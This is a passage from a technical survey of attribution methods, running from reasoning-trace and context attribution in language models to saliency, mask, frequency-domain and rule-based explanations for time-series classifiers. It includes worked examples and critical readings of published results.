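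*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) instead traces flow towards the answer through the attention weights. Its method, FlowTracer, needs an answer at a definite place in the text, so it doesn't yet suit open-ended writing. Very long contexts may also make the attention graph noisier.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, which fills the matrix by deleting one sentence or reasoning step at a time. After each deletion, it runs the model once over the remaining text and records the change in the log-probability of every later step. Each run fills a whole column, so 10 prompt sentences and 40 reasoning steps need 50 runs, plus one on the full text. A linear regression then turns the changes into scores.

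Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT outperformed an earlier masking method in a deletion test by up to 15–30%, depending on the model. AttriCoT's scores measure direct effects, because all the other steps stay in place. A user who wants the total influence of a prompt sentence still has to combine the scores along paths.

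DeltaTrace compares a run on the original prompt with one on a masked prompt. It can explain the reasoning and the answer together, which avoids multiplying shares. In the example with p, q and r, the effect of p on r then counts directly, because r is part of the target. But every reasoning token also counts, including any that had no bearing on the answer.

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks, using Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace had the best area in the deletion test, where lower is better, on 10 of them. On mathematics problems it scored 0.232, against 0.349 for FlashTrace, an earlier 2026 method that follows importance back through the response in a few steps. When the model had to retrieve eight items from a long text, the top 10% of tokens contained only 14% of the marked evidence with DeltaTrace and 8% with FlashTrace. FlashTrace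 had the better deletion score on that task, 0.352 against 0.429 for DeltaTrace, even though it found less of the marked evidence.

### Second-order scores

Other work tries to improve the individual rows. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, address the zero gradients that also motivated integrated gradients. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, the slope is 0 but the second derivative is 2. HETA therefore includes second derivatives, which form a matrix called the Hessian. Its score for token i is

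Rᵢ = Mᵢ · (0.5 · Sᵢ + 0.5 · Kᵢ)

Mᵢ is the token's share of the attention that reaches the target, weighted by the size of the value vectors. Sᵢ measures the second derivatives for the token's embedding. Kᵢ uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities change when the token is masked. All three are zero or positive, so HETA can't show when a token counts against the target.

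Second derivatives help less with flat functions than Pramanik and colleagues suggest. One of their examples, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), is constant around (0, 0), so its gradient and second derivatives are all zero there. Their smooth example, log(1 + eᶻ), is also nearly flat at z = −10, where its first and second derivatives are both about 0.00005. In such cases only the masking term can detect a token's influence.

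HETA's reported results are nonetheless much better than those of other methods. One test disturbs the input according to a method's attribution scores and measures how much the output shifts. On GPT-J 6B, HETA scored 10.3 on a task with distant word associations, where the next best method scored 2.05, and 9.2 on questions about stories, against 1.89. On Llama-3.1 70B, it scored 9.9 and 8.6 on the same tasks, against 1.55 and 1.28.

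In another test, Pramanik and colleagues joined a story passage to a science passage and asked a question about the science. The measure is the science passage's share of the scores minus the story's share. Since the shares add up to 1, the result must lie between −1 and 1, but they report 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA and values above 2 for several other methods. These numbers can't follow the published definition, and it is unclear what they measure.

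HETA did much worse in an outside comparison. Yuan and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. When they deleted image patches on the MMStar benchmark, HETA had the highest, and therefore worst, area of eight methods, at 0.463, compared with 0.384 for AttnLRP and 0.352 for VTRACE. This was a hard test for HETA, which Pramanik and colleagues designed for text and for one output token at a time. Still, its large lead in the original paper needs confirmation.

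HETA also takes a lot of computation, so Pramanik and colleagues approximate the second derivatives within windows of 512 tokens, and for the 70B model they compute them in only the last six layers.

### Averaging over possible replacements

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a mask or baseline. They treat a missing token as one that could have been anything, and compare the probability of the response r with and without knowledge of token i:

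Rᵢ = log [ P(r | prompt) / P(r | prompt with token i unknown) ]

The denominator is an average over every token in the vocabulary, with each possible replacement weighted by its probability given the rest of the prompt. These weights come from applying Bayes' rule to the model's next-token probabilities.

Suppose a response has probability 0.8 if the prompt says "France" and 0.02 if it says "Italy", and the rest of the prompt makes the two equally likely. The response's average probability is 0.41, so "France" scores log(0.8/0.41) = 0.67. If the rest of the prompt already makes "France" 99% certain, the average rises to 0.79 and the score falls to 0.01. A score near zero can therefore mean that a token was predictable, even though changing it would change the answer.

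A negative score means other tokens would have made the response more likely. In one case, Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled answer to a question about a space probe, and the second half of the word "Passage" in the prompt had a negative score. The replacement the model ranked highest was the ending of "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the word to "Sentence", the answer became more coherent.

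Shilpika and colleagues applied the method to eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and seven short prompts. In four faithfulness tests on six of the models, it was usually better than or close to five established methods. Seven prompts are too few to rank the methods, and none called for long reasoning. The amount of computation is also a serious obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 30-token prompt has 1.5 million possible single-token replacements. They suggest averaging over only the most probable ones.

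### Scoring sentences and documents

When the prompt contains search results or long documents, users usually want to know which passage an answer came from. Context attribution gives each sentence or document one score. Its best-known method is ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It keeps the response fixed, removes random sets of passages and records the response's probability on a logarithmic scale each time. It then fits a linear model

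score ≈ b + s₁w₁ + … + sₙwₙ

where wᵢ is 1 if passage i is present and 0 if not. The weight sᵢ is the passage's attribution. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero, on the assumption that only a few passages matter.

Random removal can reveal repeated evidence that leave-one-out misses. Suppose the response scores 1 if at least one of two passages is present and 0 if both are missing. If each passage is present in a random half of the runs, a linear fit without a sparsity penalty gives each passage a weight of 0.5. But Pramanik and colleagues list redundancy among ContextCite's weaknesses. A sparse fit based on few runs may well keep only one of the two passages.

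The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of runs. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with AI agents that contained a median of 77 sentences, but used only 64 removals. 64 measurements can't determine 77 weights, and the penalty set all but a handful of the weights to zero. Tracing the target to its sources, and then those sources to their own, improved every measure for all four models.

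*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two common tests. The first deletes the highest-scoring passages. The second checks whether the scores predict the relative effects of removing different sets of passages, which is close to what ContextCite optimises. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) addresses another complication, how much information remains after a removal.

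These tests measure how much an answer depends on part of the prompt, which differs from whether that part supports the answer. If a model learned during training that Paris is the capital of France, removing a document that says so may barely change the answer. The document's low score then accurately reflects how the model produced the answer, but a reader looking for a citation would wrongly dismiss the document.

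Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, reduce the computation needed for leave-one-out, which normally takes one model run per token or passage. Their method removes tokens gradually by suppressing their attention scores, with a variable between 0 and 1 controlling how much each token is suppressed. A backward pass gives the first-order effects of all these variables at once, and derivatives in random directions estimate the higher-order effects. The algorithm then computes exact values for the few tokens with the largest expected errors.

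The number of evaluations needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε and doesn't depend on the prompt's length. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do fundamentally better. The guarantee requires stability, meaning that the higher-order effects shrink quickly enough however long the prompt is. Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this, but the experiment was a small retrieval task. Each evaluation also takes more computation than an ordinary run and requires access to the model's internals.

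Commercial services often return only text, without the probabilities that ContextCite needs. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a local substitute model with 181 million parameters to score the sentences. The heatmap depends on how well the substitute imitates the commercial model. This is hard to check because open-ended answers have no known correct attribution.

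## Why do image methods fail on multivariate time series, and what replaces them?

A multivariate time series records several variables over the same period. For example, a hospital monitor might log heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen every five minutes. The data form a grid with one row per variable and one column per time step. A heatmap of the same size gives each cell a score.

A multivariate time series can be laid out as a grid, like an image, with a row for each variable and a column for each time step, but only the columns have an inherent order. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Balestra, Li and Müller, 2023) points out that swapping two columns changes the order of events, whereas the rows can be rearranged without changing anything but the layout. In an image, either swap would damage the content.

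Attribution formulas ignore this difference and treat every cell as a separate input. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, object that this discards context. They give the example of a trading model that recommends selling just after a price peak. Recognising a peak requires three consecutive prices, so no single price explains the recommendation.

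### A benchmark with planted signals

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested the usual methods on such grids. They generated 70 datasets with 50 variables and 50 time steps, filling each grid with noise from one of seven processes, such as independent Gaussian values, noisy sine waves or series in which each value depends on the one before. They then put a signal in some of the cells, usually by adding 1 for the positive class and subtracting 1 for the negative class.

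Across the ten layouts, the signal could fill a box in the middle of the grid, a box that moved from one example to the next, a few time steps or a few variables. In two layouts, the class depended on the signal's position instead of its sign. The largest boxes covered more than 35% of the grid, and the rarest signals covered less than 5%.

Ismail and colleagues trained two recurrent networks, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis. They reported results only for models with more than 95% accuracy. The ten attribution methods included the gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and an estimate of Shapley values.

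Precision and recall measured how well the heatmaps matched the planted cells. Precision is the share of highlighted cells that contain signal, and recall is the share of signal cells that the heatmap highlights. Both give more weight to cells with higher scores. If 5 of the 50 variables carry signal at a time step and the heatmap highlights all 50 equally, recall for that step is 100% but precision is 10%.

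The methods usually found the right time steps but highlighted nearly all the variables at those steps. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method, and many heatmaps were hardly better than random scores. A deletion test would not have revealed the problem, because in most cases the methods whose deletions reduced accuracy fastest had the lowest precision and recall.

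As with planted words in text, a model may not rely on the planted cells. Ismail and colleagues allow for models that ignore some of the signal, but a model can also use cells that contain only noise. Suppose a classifier adds up all 2,500 cells, 900 of which carry signal. The total is about +900 or −900, and independent Gaussian noise typically shifts it by only 50, so the classifier is almost never wrong. A flat gradient map would be faithful to this classifier but have a precision of only 36%. Unlike this classifier, the real models did single out time steps, but some of the low precision may still reflect the models and not the heatmaps.

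### Why an image network gave better maps

Ismail and colleagues also trained an ordinary image network on the same grids. This network slides small two-dimensional filters over neighbouring cells. Its heatmaps highlighted the right variables as well as the right times, while the TCN's highlighted whole time steps.

Another experiment used handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels. A TCN can read a digit as 28 variables over 28 steps, two variables over 392 steps, or one variable over 784 steps. The heatmaps were easy to interpret with one variable but harder with two or 28.

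Ismail and colleagues conclude that attribution breaks down when a model receives time and variables as two different kinds of axis, because the scores conflate the two. They leave the exact mathematical mechanism open. The way a TCN reads its input probably contributes. Its first layer combines all the variables at a time step into weighted sums h₁, h₂ and so on. If the filters cover one step each, the gradient for variable i at time t is

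∂f/∂xᵢₜ = Σₖ wₖᵢ · ∂f/∂hₖₜ

The factors ∂f/∂hₖₜ are the same for every variable at time step t. If the step matters to the output, any variable with a sizeable weight can get a high score, whether or not it carries signal in this example. An image network's filters cover only a few rows, so variables further apart don't share these factors.

Ismail and colleagues warn against concluding that people should treat time series as images, because that often makes the model less accurate and increases the number of dimensions. The planted boxes also suited the image network because they put the signal in adjacent rows, whereas the order of the rows in real data is arbitrary.

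Balestra and colleagues tested whether heatmaps follow a variable when it moves to another row. They took five real datasets with one variable each, added rows of noise, and trained networks with the real variable in different rows. Then they computed the rank correlation between the heatmaps' scores for the real variable's time points. For integrated gradients on heartbeat recordings, the correlation was 0.21 for a TCN, 0.42 for a transformer and 0.97 for an LSTM. The LSTM's result is less impressive because its heatmaps mostly highlighted the last few time steps. Since the networks were trained separately, some of the disagreement may come from differences between them.

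### Temporal saliency rescaling

To separate time from variables, Ismail and colleagues propose **temporal saliency rescaling** (TSR), which works on top of an existing attribution method. For example, take two variables, A and B, over three time steps, and a model that computes

f = ½ · Σₜ (Aₜ + Bₜ)²

The gradient at each step is Aₜ + Bₜ for both variables, so a gradient map can't distinguish them.

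| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Value of B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for A | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Gradient for B | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| TSR score for A | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| TSR score for B | 0 | 20 | 0 |

TSR computes the last two rows as follows:

1. It sets all variables at one time step to zero, recomputes the heatmap and adds up the absolute changes in the scores. Masking step 2 reduces both gradients there from 5 to 0, so the step's time score is 10. Steps 1 and 3 score 2 each.
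2. It drops every time step whose score is below a threshold. With a threshold of 5, only step 2 remains.
3. At each remaining step, it sets one variable at a time to zero and again adds up the changes. Without A, both gradients fall from 5 to 1, a total change of 8. Without B, they fall from 5 to 4, a total change of 2.
4. It multiplies the two scores, which gives 10 · 8 = 80 for A and 10 · 2 = 20 for B.

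The published pseudocode masks a variable's whole row in the third step, but the description and the cost estimate both refer to single cells.

For the TCN, TSR raised the gradient method's area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the box was in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. The maximum is 1, so these are improvements on a poor result. TSR also made heatmaps clearer for most other methods, but not for SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP, which add random noise to the input.

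TSR discards the sign of the scores. It also represents a missing value as zero. This suits the benchmark, because most of its noise processes average zero, but it does not suit every real sensor.

The main drawback of TSR is the amount of computation. For T time steps and N variables, it needs about T + pTN heatmaps, where p is the share of time steps that pass the threshold. A 50 × 50 grid needs 300 heatmaps if 10% of the steps pass and 2,550 if all do. A faster version masks each whole row and column once, which takes only T + N = 100 heatmaps. But it gives each variable a single score, so it can't show that a variable matters only at certain times. In the example, it would give A a score of 20 at step 3, where A is zero.

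### Learned masks

Mask methods look for a small set of cells that is enough to preserve the prediction. The mask has a number m between 0 and 1 for each cell, which mixes the real value x with a replacement r:

x̃ = m · x + (1 − m) · r

An optimiser adjusts the mask to keep as few real values as possible while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. The finished mask is the heatmap, with scores near 1 for the cells that the prediction depends on.

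Dynamask, the method that Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced, normally takes the replacement from the same variable at nearby times, for example as a moving average. It minimises a sum of three terms:

- the change in the prediction
- the distance from a mask that keeps a chosen share of the cells and drops the rest
- an optional penalty on jumps, Σ |mₜ₊₁,ᵢ − mₜ,ᵢ|

The user can set the share or search for the smallest one that keeps the change in the prediction below a limit.

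*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) argues that replacing values with a local average can be misleading. Suppose a series has regular spikes, and the model reacts only to an unusually large one at the end. Replacing an ordinary spike with a flat average creates an unusual series, which may change the prediction and make the spike seem important. A better replacement would be another ordinary spike.

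Enguehard's method, ExtremalMask, therefore trains a small network to produce the replacements along with the mask. It minimises the change in the prediction plus λ₁ Σ|m| plus λ₂ Σ|r|, where m is the mask and r is the replacements. Without the last term, the network could copy the input, and the mask could be zero everywhere. ExtremalMask has no penalty on jumps. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) goes further by training the replacements to resemble contrasting examples while keeping them within the range of realistic data.

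Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their method on simulated series with three variables. A hidden state determines whether the label at each step depends on the second or the third variable, so the important cells are known. Enguehard later repeated the test. The table shows precision and recall, averaged over thresholds.

| Method | 2021: precision | 2021: recall | 2023: precision | 2023: recall |
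|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtremalMask | – | – | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

Integrated gradients went from much less precise than Dynamask in one implementation to much more precise in another. Enguehard attributes the differences to problems in the original code. Whatever the cause, a comparison that depends this much on the implementation is weak evidence for choosing a method.

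Enguehard also tested the methods on a model that predicts deaths in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data. When the 20% of cells that each method ranked highest were replaced with zeros, the model's accuracy was 0.943 for ExtremalMask and between 0.968 and 0.983 for the other methods. The accuracy was 0.951 when ExtremalMask used a fixed replacement of zero instead of a learned one, so most of its advantage in this test didn't come from learning the replacements. Like TSR scores, the masks have no sign.

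### Scoring readings as they arrive

Some models update their prediction with every new reading. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, introduced FIT (Feature Importance in Time) to explain each change. It scores a set of variables S at time t by how much of the latest shift in the prediction they account for:

score = KL(new ‖ old) − KL(new ‖ partial)

"New" is the model's prediction with all the readings at time t, "old" is its prediction from the previous step, and "partial" is the prediction with only the readings in S added. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two predictions. FIT computes the partial prediction by averaging the model's outputs over plausible values for the other variables, which a separate network generates.

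Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so KL(new ‖ old) is 0.83. If the new blood pressure alone would have raised the risk to 0.6, the remaining divergence is 0.09, and blood pressure scores 0.83 − 0.09 = 0.74. If the new heart rate alone would have raised it to 0.3, the remaining divergence is 0.53, and heart rate scores 0.30.

If the risk then stays at 0.8 because the blood pressure is still dangerously low, the first term is zero and no reading can have a positive score, since FIT only explains changes in a prediction.

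FIT was built to detect changes, so its test results depend on whether only changes count as important. Tonekaboni and colleagues used simulated data with hidden states and counted a cell as important only at the moment when the state changed. The area under FIT's precision–recall curve was 0.171, and no other method exceeded 0.041. Crabbé and van der Schaar counted the variable that determined the label as important at every time step, and FIT's precision was then only 0.44, lower than that of integrated gradients.

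Integrated gradients also has versions for sequences. The original method fades in the whole series from a baseline, usually all zeros or the average input (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023, *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*). Sequential integrated gradients instead fades in one time step while keeping the rest of the series fixed. Temporal integrated gradients scores each time step for the prediction made at that step, so it produces one heatmap for the whole series instead of a separate one for every prediction. These versions change only the path or the target of the original calculation, and neither involves optimisation.

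### Information bottlenecks

A newer group of methods describes an explanation as compression. The goal is to keep a part X′ of the series X that reveals as little as possible about the whole series but as much as possible about the model's prediction Y. With I for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, the method minimises

I(X; X′) − α · I(X′; Y)

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, describe the August 2026 version of one such method, TimeX++. Because mutual information is impractical to compute for long series, TimeX++ minimises several substitutes. One network estimates the probability of keeping each cell, and a second fills in the masked series to make it look realistic. The training penalises

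- a change in the model's prediction
- probabilities that differ from a preset rate, 50% by default
- jumps in the probabilities between neighbouring time steps
- completed series that differ from real data or stray too far from a reference version.

The earlier TimeX also trained a second, more transparent model to imitate the original, but TimeX++ doesn't need one. The 2026 version can also generate counterfactuals, which are altered series that would receive a different label.

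Zheng and colleagues compared TimeX++ with six other attribution methods. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for several of them. WinIT is an occlusion method designed for time series. The datasets with two and four variables are simulated, and the heartbeat recordings (ECG) are real.

| Method | Four variables, transformer | Four variables, LSTM | Four variables, convolutional network | Two variables, transformer | ECG, transformer |
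|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX++ | 0.759 | 0.405 | 0.782 | 0.947 | 0.660 |
| TimeX | 0.688 | 0.130 | 0.702 | 0.867 | 0.472 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.330 | 0.237 | 0.598 | 0.869 | 0.418 |
| Dynamask | 0.314 | 0.284 | 0.455 | 0.139 | 0.328 |
| WinIT | 0.281 | 0.352 | 0.533 | 0.167 | 0.305 |

TimeX++ scores best in every column, but not in every test. On simulated single-variable data with a convolutional network, integrated gradients scored 0.991 and TimeX++ scored 0.913. Integrated gradients also beat Dynamask in four of the five columns, so a method made for time series isn't automatically better than a general one. The comparison comes from the developers of TimeX++ and leaves out ExtremalMask and FIT.

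In one of the TimeX++ paper's own checks, removing the penalty for changing the model's prediction lowered the ECG score only from 0.660 to 0.621. None of the other penalties involves the classifier, so TimeX++ may find the marked part of a heartbeat mainly from the shape of the signal. The heatmap would then be plausible without showing what the classifier used. The classifier clearly mattered on the simulated data with four variables, where removing the same penalty lowered the score from 0.759 to 0.095.

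TimeX++'s clearest advantage is speed. After 3 to 15 minutes of training, it needs only one pass through its network for each new series. On a dataset of boiler sensors, integrated gradients took about 136 times as long to produce the heatmaps. Dynamask took about 4,000 times as long because it fits a new mask for every series.

### Heatmaps in intensive care

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) tried 14 methods on a model that predicts every five minutes whether a patient's circulation will fail within 12 hours. Seven days of data for one patient contain 231 variables at 2,016 time steps, or 465,696 cells.

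Gradient and occlusion methods produce a separate heatmap for every prediction, which adds up to about 939 million scores per patient. There is no established way to combine them. Heatmaps for consecutive predictions also looked very different, even though the patient was already in circulatory failure and was unlikely to have changed much in five minutes.

The gradient methods put most of the attribution on the current time step and almost none on earlier ones, so they showed little about what had led to the failure. Methods that remove or shuffle values sometimes highlighted readings taken after the prediction. A later reading can't affect the output of a model that sees only the past, so these scores suggest that the model had access to later data or that the software assigned the scores incorrectly. Yadav and Subbian instead blame the methods.

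Some methods designed for sequences also had problems. Temporal integrated gradients concentrated on one or two variables and varied little over time. FIT's scores changed abruptly. RETAIN, a network whose attention weights serve as the heatmap, gave high scores to nearly all the variables, but only after the failure had begun. Dynamask and ExtremalMask produced smoother heatmaps whose scores rose as the failure approached. Yadav and Subbian recommend both for debugging models.

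The evidence for this recommendation is limited. Yadav and Subbian judged two patients' heatmaps by eye and did not test whether the heatmaps were faithful. The comparison was also uneven, because they looked at gradient heatmaps for two separate predictions, while the mask methods produced one heatmap for the whole stay. A single mask covers all the predictions, so it can't show how the explanation changes between them.

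### Should the scores be smooth?

When a model makes nearly the same prediction for two almost identical inputs, it seems reasonable to expect similar explanations. Balestra and colleagues apply this idea to overlapping time windows. They argue that moving the window may change the scores, because the context changes, but should leave the ranking of the shared readings much the same.

Even this can be too strict. Suppose a model uses only the latest reading. For the prediction at 14:00, the reading from 14:00 gets all the attribution, and five minutes later the reading from 14:05 gets it. The two heatmaps have no highlighted cells in common, although the model did the same thing both times. Aligning the heatmaps by time before the prediction would make them identical. Since the gradient maps in the intensive-care study mostly highlighted the current step, this shift may account for much of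 the difference between those maps.

Smooth data don't require smooth scores within a single heatmap either. If a patient's blood pressure stays the same for an hour, all twelve readings contain the same information, and the model may rely on just one. A heatmap that spreads the attribution over the hour is then easier to read but less faithful. Scores may also need to change abruptly when an event is sudden. In one of Tonekaboni and colleagues' simulations, the label changes as soon as one variable spikes, so the correct heatmap highlights a single cell.

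A penalty on jumps favours smooth heatmaps whatever the model did. In a mask of zeros and ones, an isolated highlighted cell adds 2 to the penalty, one for the jump up and one for the jump down. A block of twelve neighbouring cells also adds 2, but twelve isolated cells add 24. Zheng and colleagues justify their penalty by arguing that meaningful features in a time series usually form continuous segments. That is reasonable for the shape of a heartbeat but less so for a single laboratory result. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe smoothness more cautiously, as a prior belief or a preference of the user.

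With a mask method, the user can check whether smoothing makes the explanation less faithful to the model by fitting the mask with and without the smoothness penalty, keeping the same share of cells each time. If both masks preserve the prediction equally well, the smoother one is easier to read and no less faithful. If the smoother mask changes the prediction more, some of the jumps that the penalty removed probably reflected what the model used.

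## Should a signal be explained by time points, frequencies or shapes?

The scores and masks in the previous section all refer to individual readings, but for some models no selection of readings makes a useful explanation. The simplest case is a model that detects the pitch of a pure tone. It uses every reading rather than any particular peak or trough, so a heatmap over time is coloured from end to end, while a heatmap over frequencies is coloured only at the tone's frequency.

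Suppose a model detects the rapid oscillation (1, −1, 1, −1) in four readings by computing f = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄. The output is 4, and gradient×input gives every reading a score of 1. Raising the whole signal by 3 makes it (4, 2, 4, 2). The output is still 4 because the model ignores the mean, but the scores become (4, −2, 4, −2), so half the readings now seem to count against the oscillation. Scoring by frequency gives the same explanation for both signals, with 4 for the oscillation and 0 for the mean.

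### Virtual inspection layers

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, showed how to get such scores from a model trained on raw signals. A Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies, with the mean as frequency zero, and the inverse transform adds the waves up again. They put both in front of the trained model:

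signal → Fourier transform → waves → inverse transform → signal → model

The two steps cancel out, so the model's output stays the same and it needs no retraining. The new layer between them has frequencies as its units, and any attribution method can treat that layer as the input.

With LRP, the relevance only has to travel one step further than usual, through the inverse transform. If xₖₙ is the value of wave k at time n, each reading is the sum xₙ = Σₖ xₖₙ, and wave k receives

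Rₖ = Σₙ (xₖₙ / xₙ) · Rₙ

For the raised signal, this gives

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | |
| Relevance over time | 4 | −2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Passed to the mean | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Passed to the oscillation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The mean accounts for 3 of the first reading's value of 4, so it receives 3 of that reading's relevance. The total relevance stays at 4.

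This simple rule is enough because the inverse transform is a weighted sum with no bias or nonlinearity, so the complications that led to LRP's other rules don't arise. Integrated gradients and Shapley values would divide such a sum in the same way, with zero as the baseline. The rule divides by xₙ, and an oscillating signal often passes through zero, so Vielhaben and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, as in the epsilon rule.

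### What frequency scores revealed about voices and heartbeats

In a test with known answers, a small network had to detect which of four frequencies were present in a signal of 2,560 readings. LRP assigned 94% of its positive relevance to the correct frequencies when the signals had little noise and 80% when they had a lot. For plain gradients, the figures were 51% and 46%. Integrated gradients and gradient×input matched LRP, but the network was nearly linear, so the test couldn't distinguish the three methods.

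Vielhaben and colleagues then explained a network that recognises a speaker's sex from recordings of spoken digits. Across time points, relevance was spread over the loud part of the recording. Across frequencies, relevance for male voices was highest at 99–156 Hz and in two higher bands near multiples of that range. For female voices, it peaked at 182–255 Hz and 392–487 Hz. The fundamental frequency is typically 85–155 Hz for male voices and 165–255 Hz for female voices.

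Another experiment planted a false clue by adding low-frequency noise only to the training recordings of the digit zero. The resulting model labelled 98% of noisy recordings "zero", whatever the digit. The time heatmap gave only a hint of this, by highlighting the silence before and after the word. The frequency heatmap put the relevance below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

The heartbeat example from Vielhaben and colleagues is less conclusive. Their classifier had 95.3% accuracy, and in 44.3% of the test beats the highest-scoring frequency was zero, which represents the mean of the signal. They conclude that the model relied on the mean instead of the features a cardiologist would use. But the recordings were single beats padded to a fixed length, so the mean may partly reflect how long a beat lasted, which is medically relevant. Shifting the mean and checking whether the label changes would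 test more directly whether the model relies on it.

### Spectrograms

A frequency heatmap has no time axis, so it can't show whether a low note came before or after a high one. The short-time Fourier transform restores some of the timing by cutting the signal into windows and transforming each one. A spectrogram plots the result with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical. An inspection layer can assign relevance to each cell.

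The window length limits how precisely such a map can show time and frequency. At 8,000 samples a second, a window of 800 samples lasts a tenth of a second and separates frequencies 10 Hz apart. A window of 80 samples is ten times as precise in time, but its frequencies are 100 Hz apart. In the four-frequency test, the share of relevance on the correct frequencies fell from 94% to 80% with windows half as long as the signal, 67% with a quarter and 36% with a tenth, although the model and its time scores stayed the same.

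Windows with abrupt edges create spurious frequencies. Smooth, overlapping windows reduce them, but then the relevance in one column of the map no longer equals the relevance of one stretch of time.

Unlike a photograph, a spectrogram has two axes that measure different things, time and frequency. A cat in a photograph is still a cat if it moves up or to the right. A sound that moves to the right in a spectrogram occurs later, but one that moves up has a different pitch and may belong to a different speaker. A voice also occupies several separate rows, at multiples of its fundamental frequency, so a method that favours one compact region, as Grad-CAM often does, can misrepresent it. *Missingness as Signal* (2026), a study of clinical data, points out a further problem when each variable has its own spectrogram. Image networks process the stack as a single picture, with nothing to preserve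 the boundaries between variables. A smooth heatmap could therefore spill from the top of the heart-rate panel into the bottom of the blood-pressure panel.

### Masking frequencies

Occlusion can also be applied to frequencies by transforming the signal, removing some frequencies, transforming it back and running the model. *timeXplain* (2020) removed whole frequency bands. It could also replace a band with the same band from another series, because a model may not handle an empty band well.

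*FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) uses thousands of random masks. A frequency's score is essentially the model's average output over the masks that keep it. On a version of the four-frequency test, with a model trained on noisy signals, the highest-scoring frequencies were correct 100% of the time, compared with 64% for LRP and 52% for integrated gradients.

FreqRISE's results on speech were mixed. In a deletion test on spectrogram cells, where a smaller area under the curve is better, it scored 0.076 for recognising digits, against 0.127 for integrated gradients and 0.134 for LRP. For recognising the speaker's sex, it scored 0.230, slightly worse than both. Some of the difference may come from the windows, because FreqRISE used smooth, overlapping ones, while the other two methods needed windows with abrupt edges to conserve relevance.

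Setting single frequencies to zero creates artefacts. *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a recording of the word "one". Keeping only 124–130 Hz and setting everything else to zero produced ripples in parts of the signal where a properly designed filter produced none. FLEXtime therefore uses such filters to split the signal into bands and learns a mask over the bands, much as Dynamask does over individual readings.

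A comparison on six tasks kept only the 10% of frequencies that each method ranked highest and measured the average probability of the correct class. FLEXtime was best or statistically tied for best on all six. On spoken digits, it reached 0.907, compared with 0.858 for FreqRISE and 0.604 for integrated gradients. On brain recordings of sleep, FLEXtime reached 0.746, FreqRISE 0.638 and integrated gradients 0.714. For one sleep stage, FLEXtime's average heatmap peaked near 13 Hz, which matches the 12–14 Hz bursts that clinicians use to recognise that stage.

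A forecasting model can also have frequency scores built in. *FreqLens* (2026) learns which frequencies to use, and the frequency-based part of its forecast is an exact sum of one contribution per frequency.

### Rules about signal values

Frequencies suit sounds and brain waves, but a cardiologist reads a heartbeat as a sequence of shapes. A heatmap can mark the stretch where a shape occurs without showing which values the model needed there. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR*, turn the scores into rules that specify those values:

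1. Compute SHAP or LIME scores and keep the readings whose scores exceed a threshold, such as the 90th percentile.
2. Vary those readings together at random and run the model on each altered series.
3. Find a range for each reading within which the predicted class stays the same.
4. Combine the ranges into a rule and measure its coverage (the share of test series that satisfy it) and its confidence (the share of those that the model puts in the same class).

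A rule might require readings 4–6 to lie between −1.7 and 0.5, readings 10–11 between −2.2 and −1.1, and readings 22–30 between 0.2 and 1.4.

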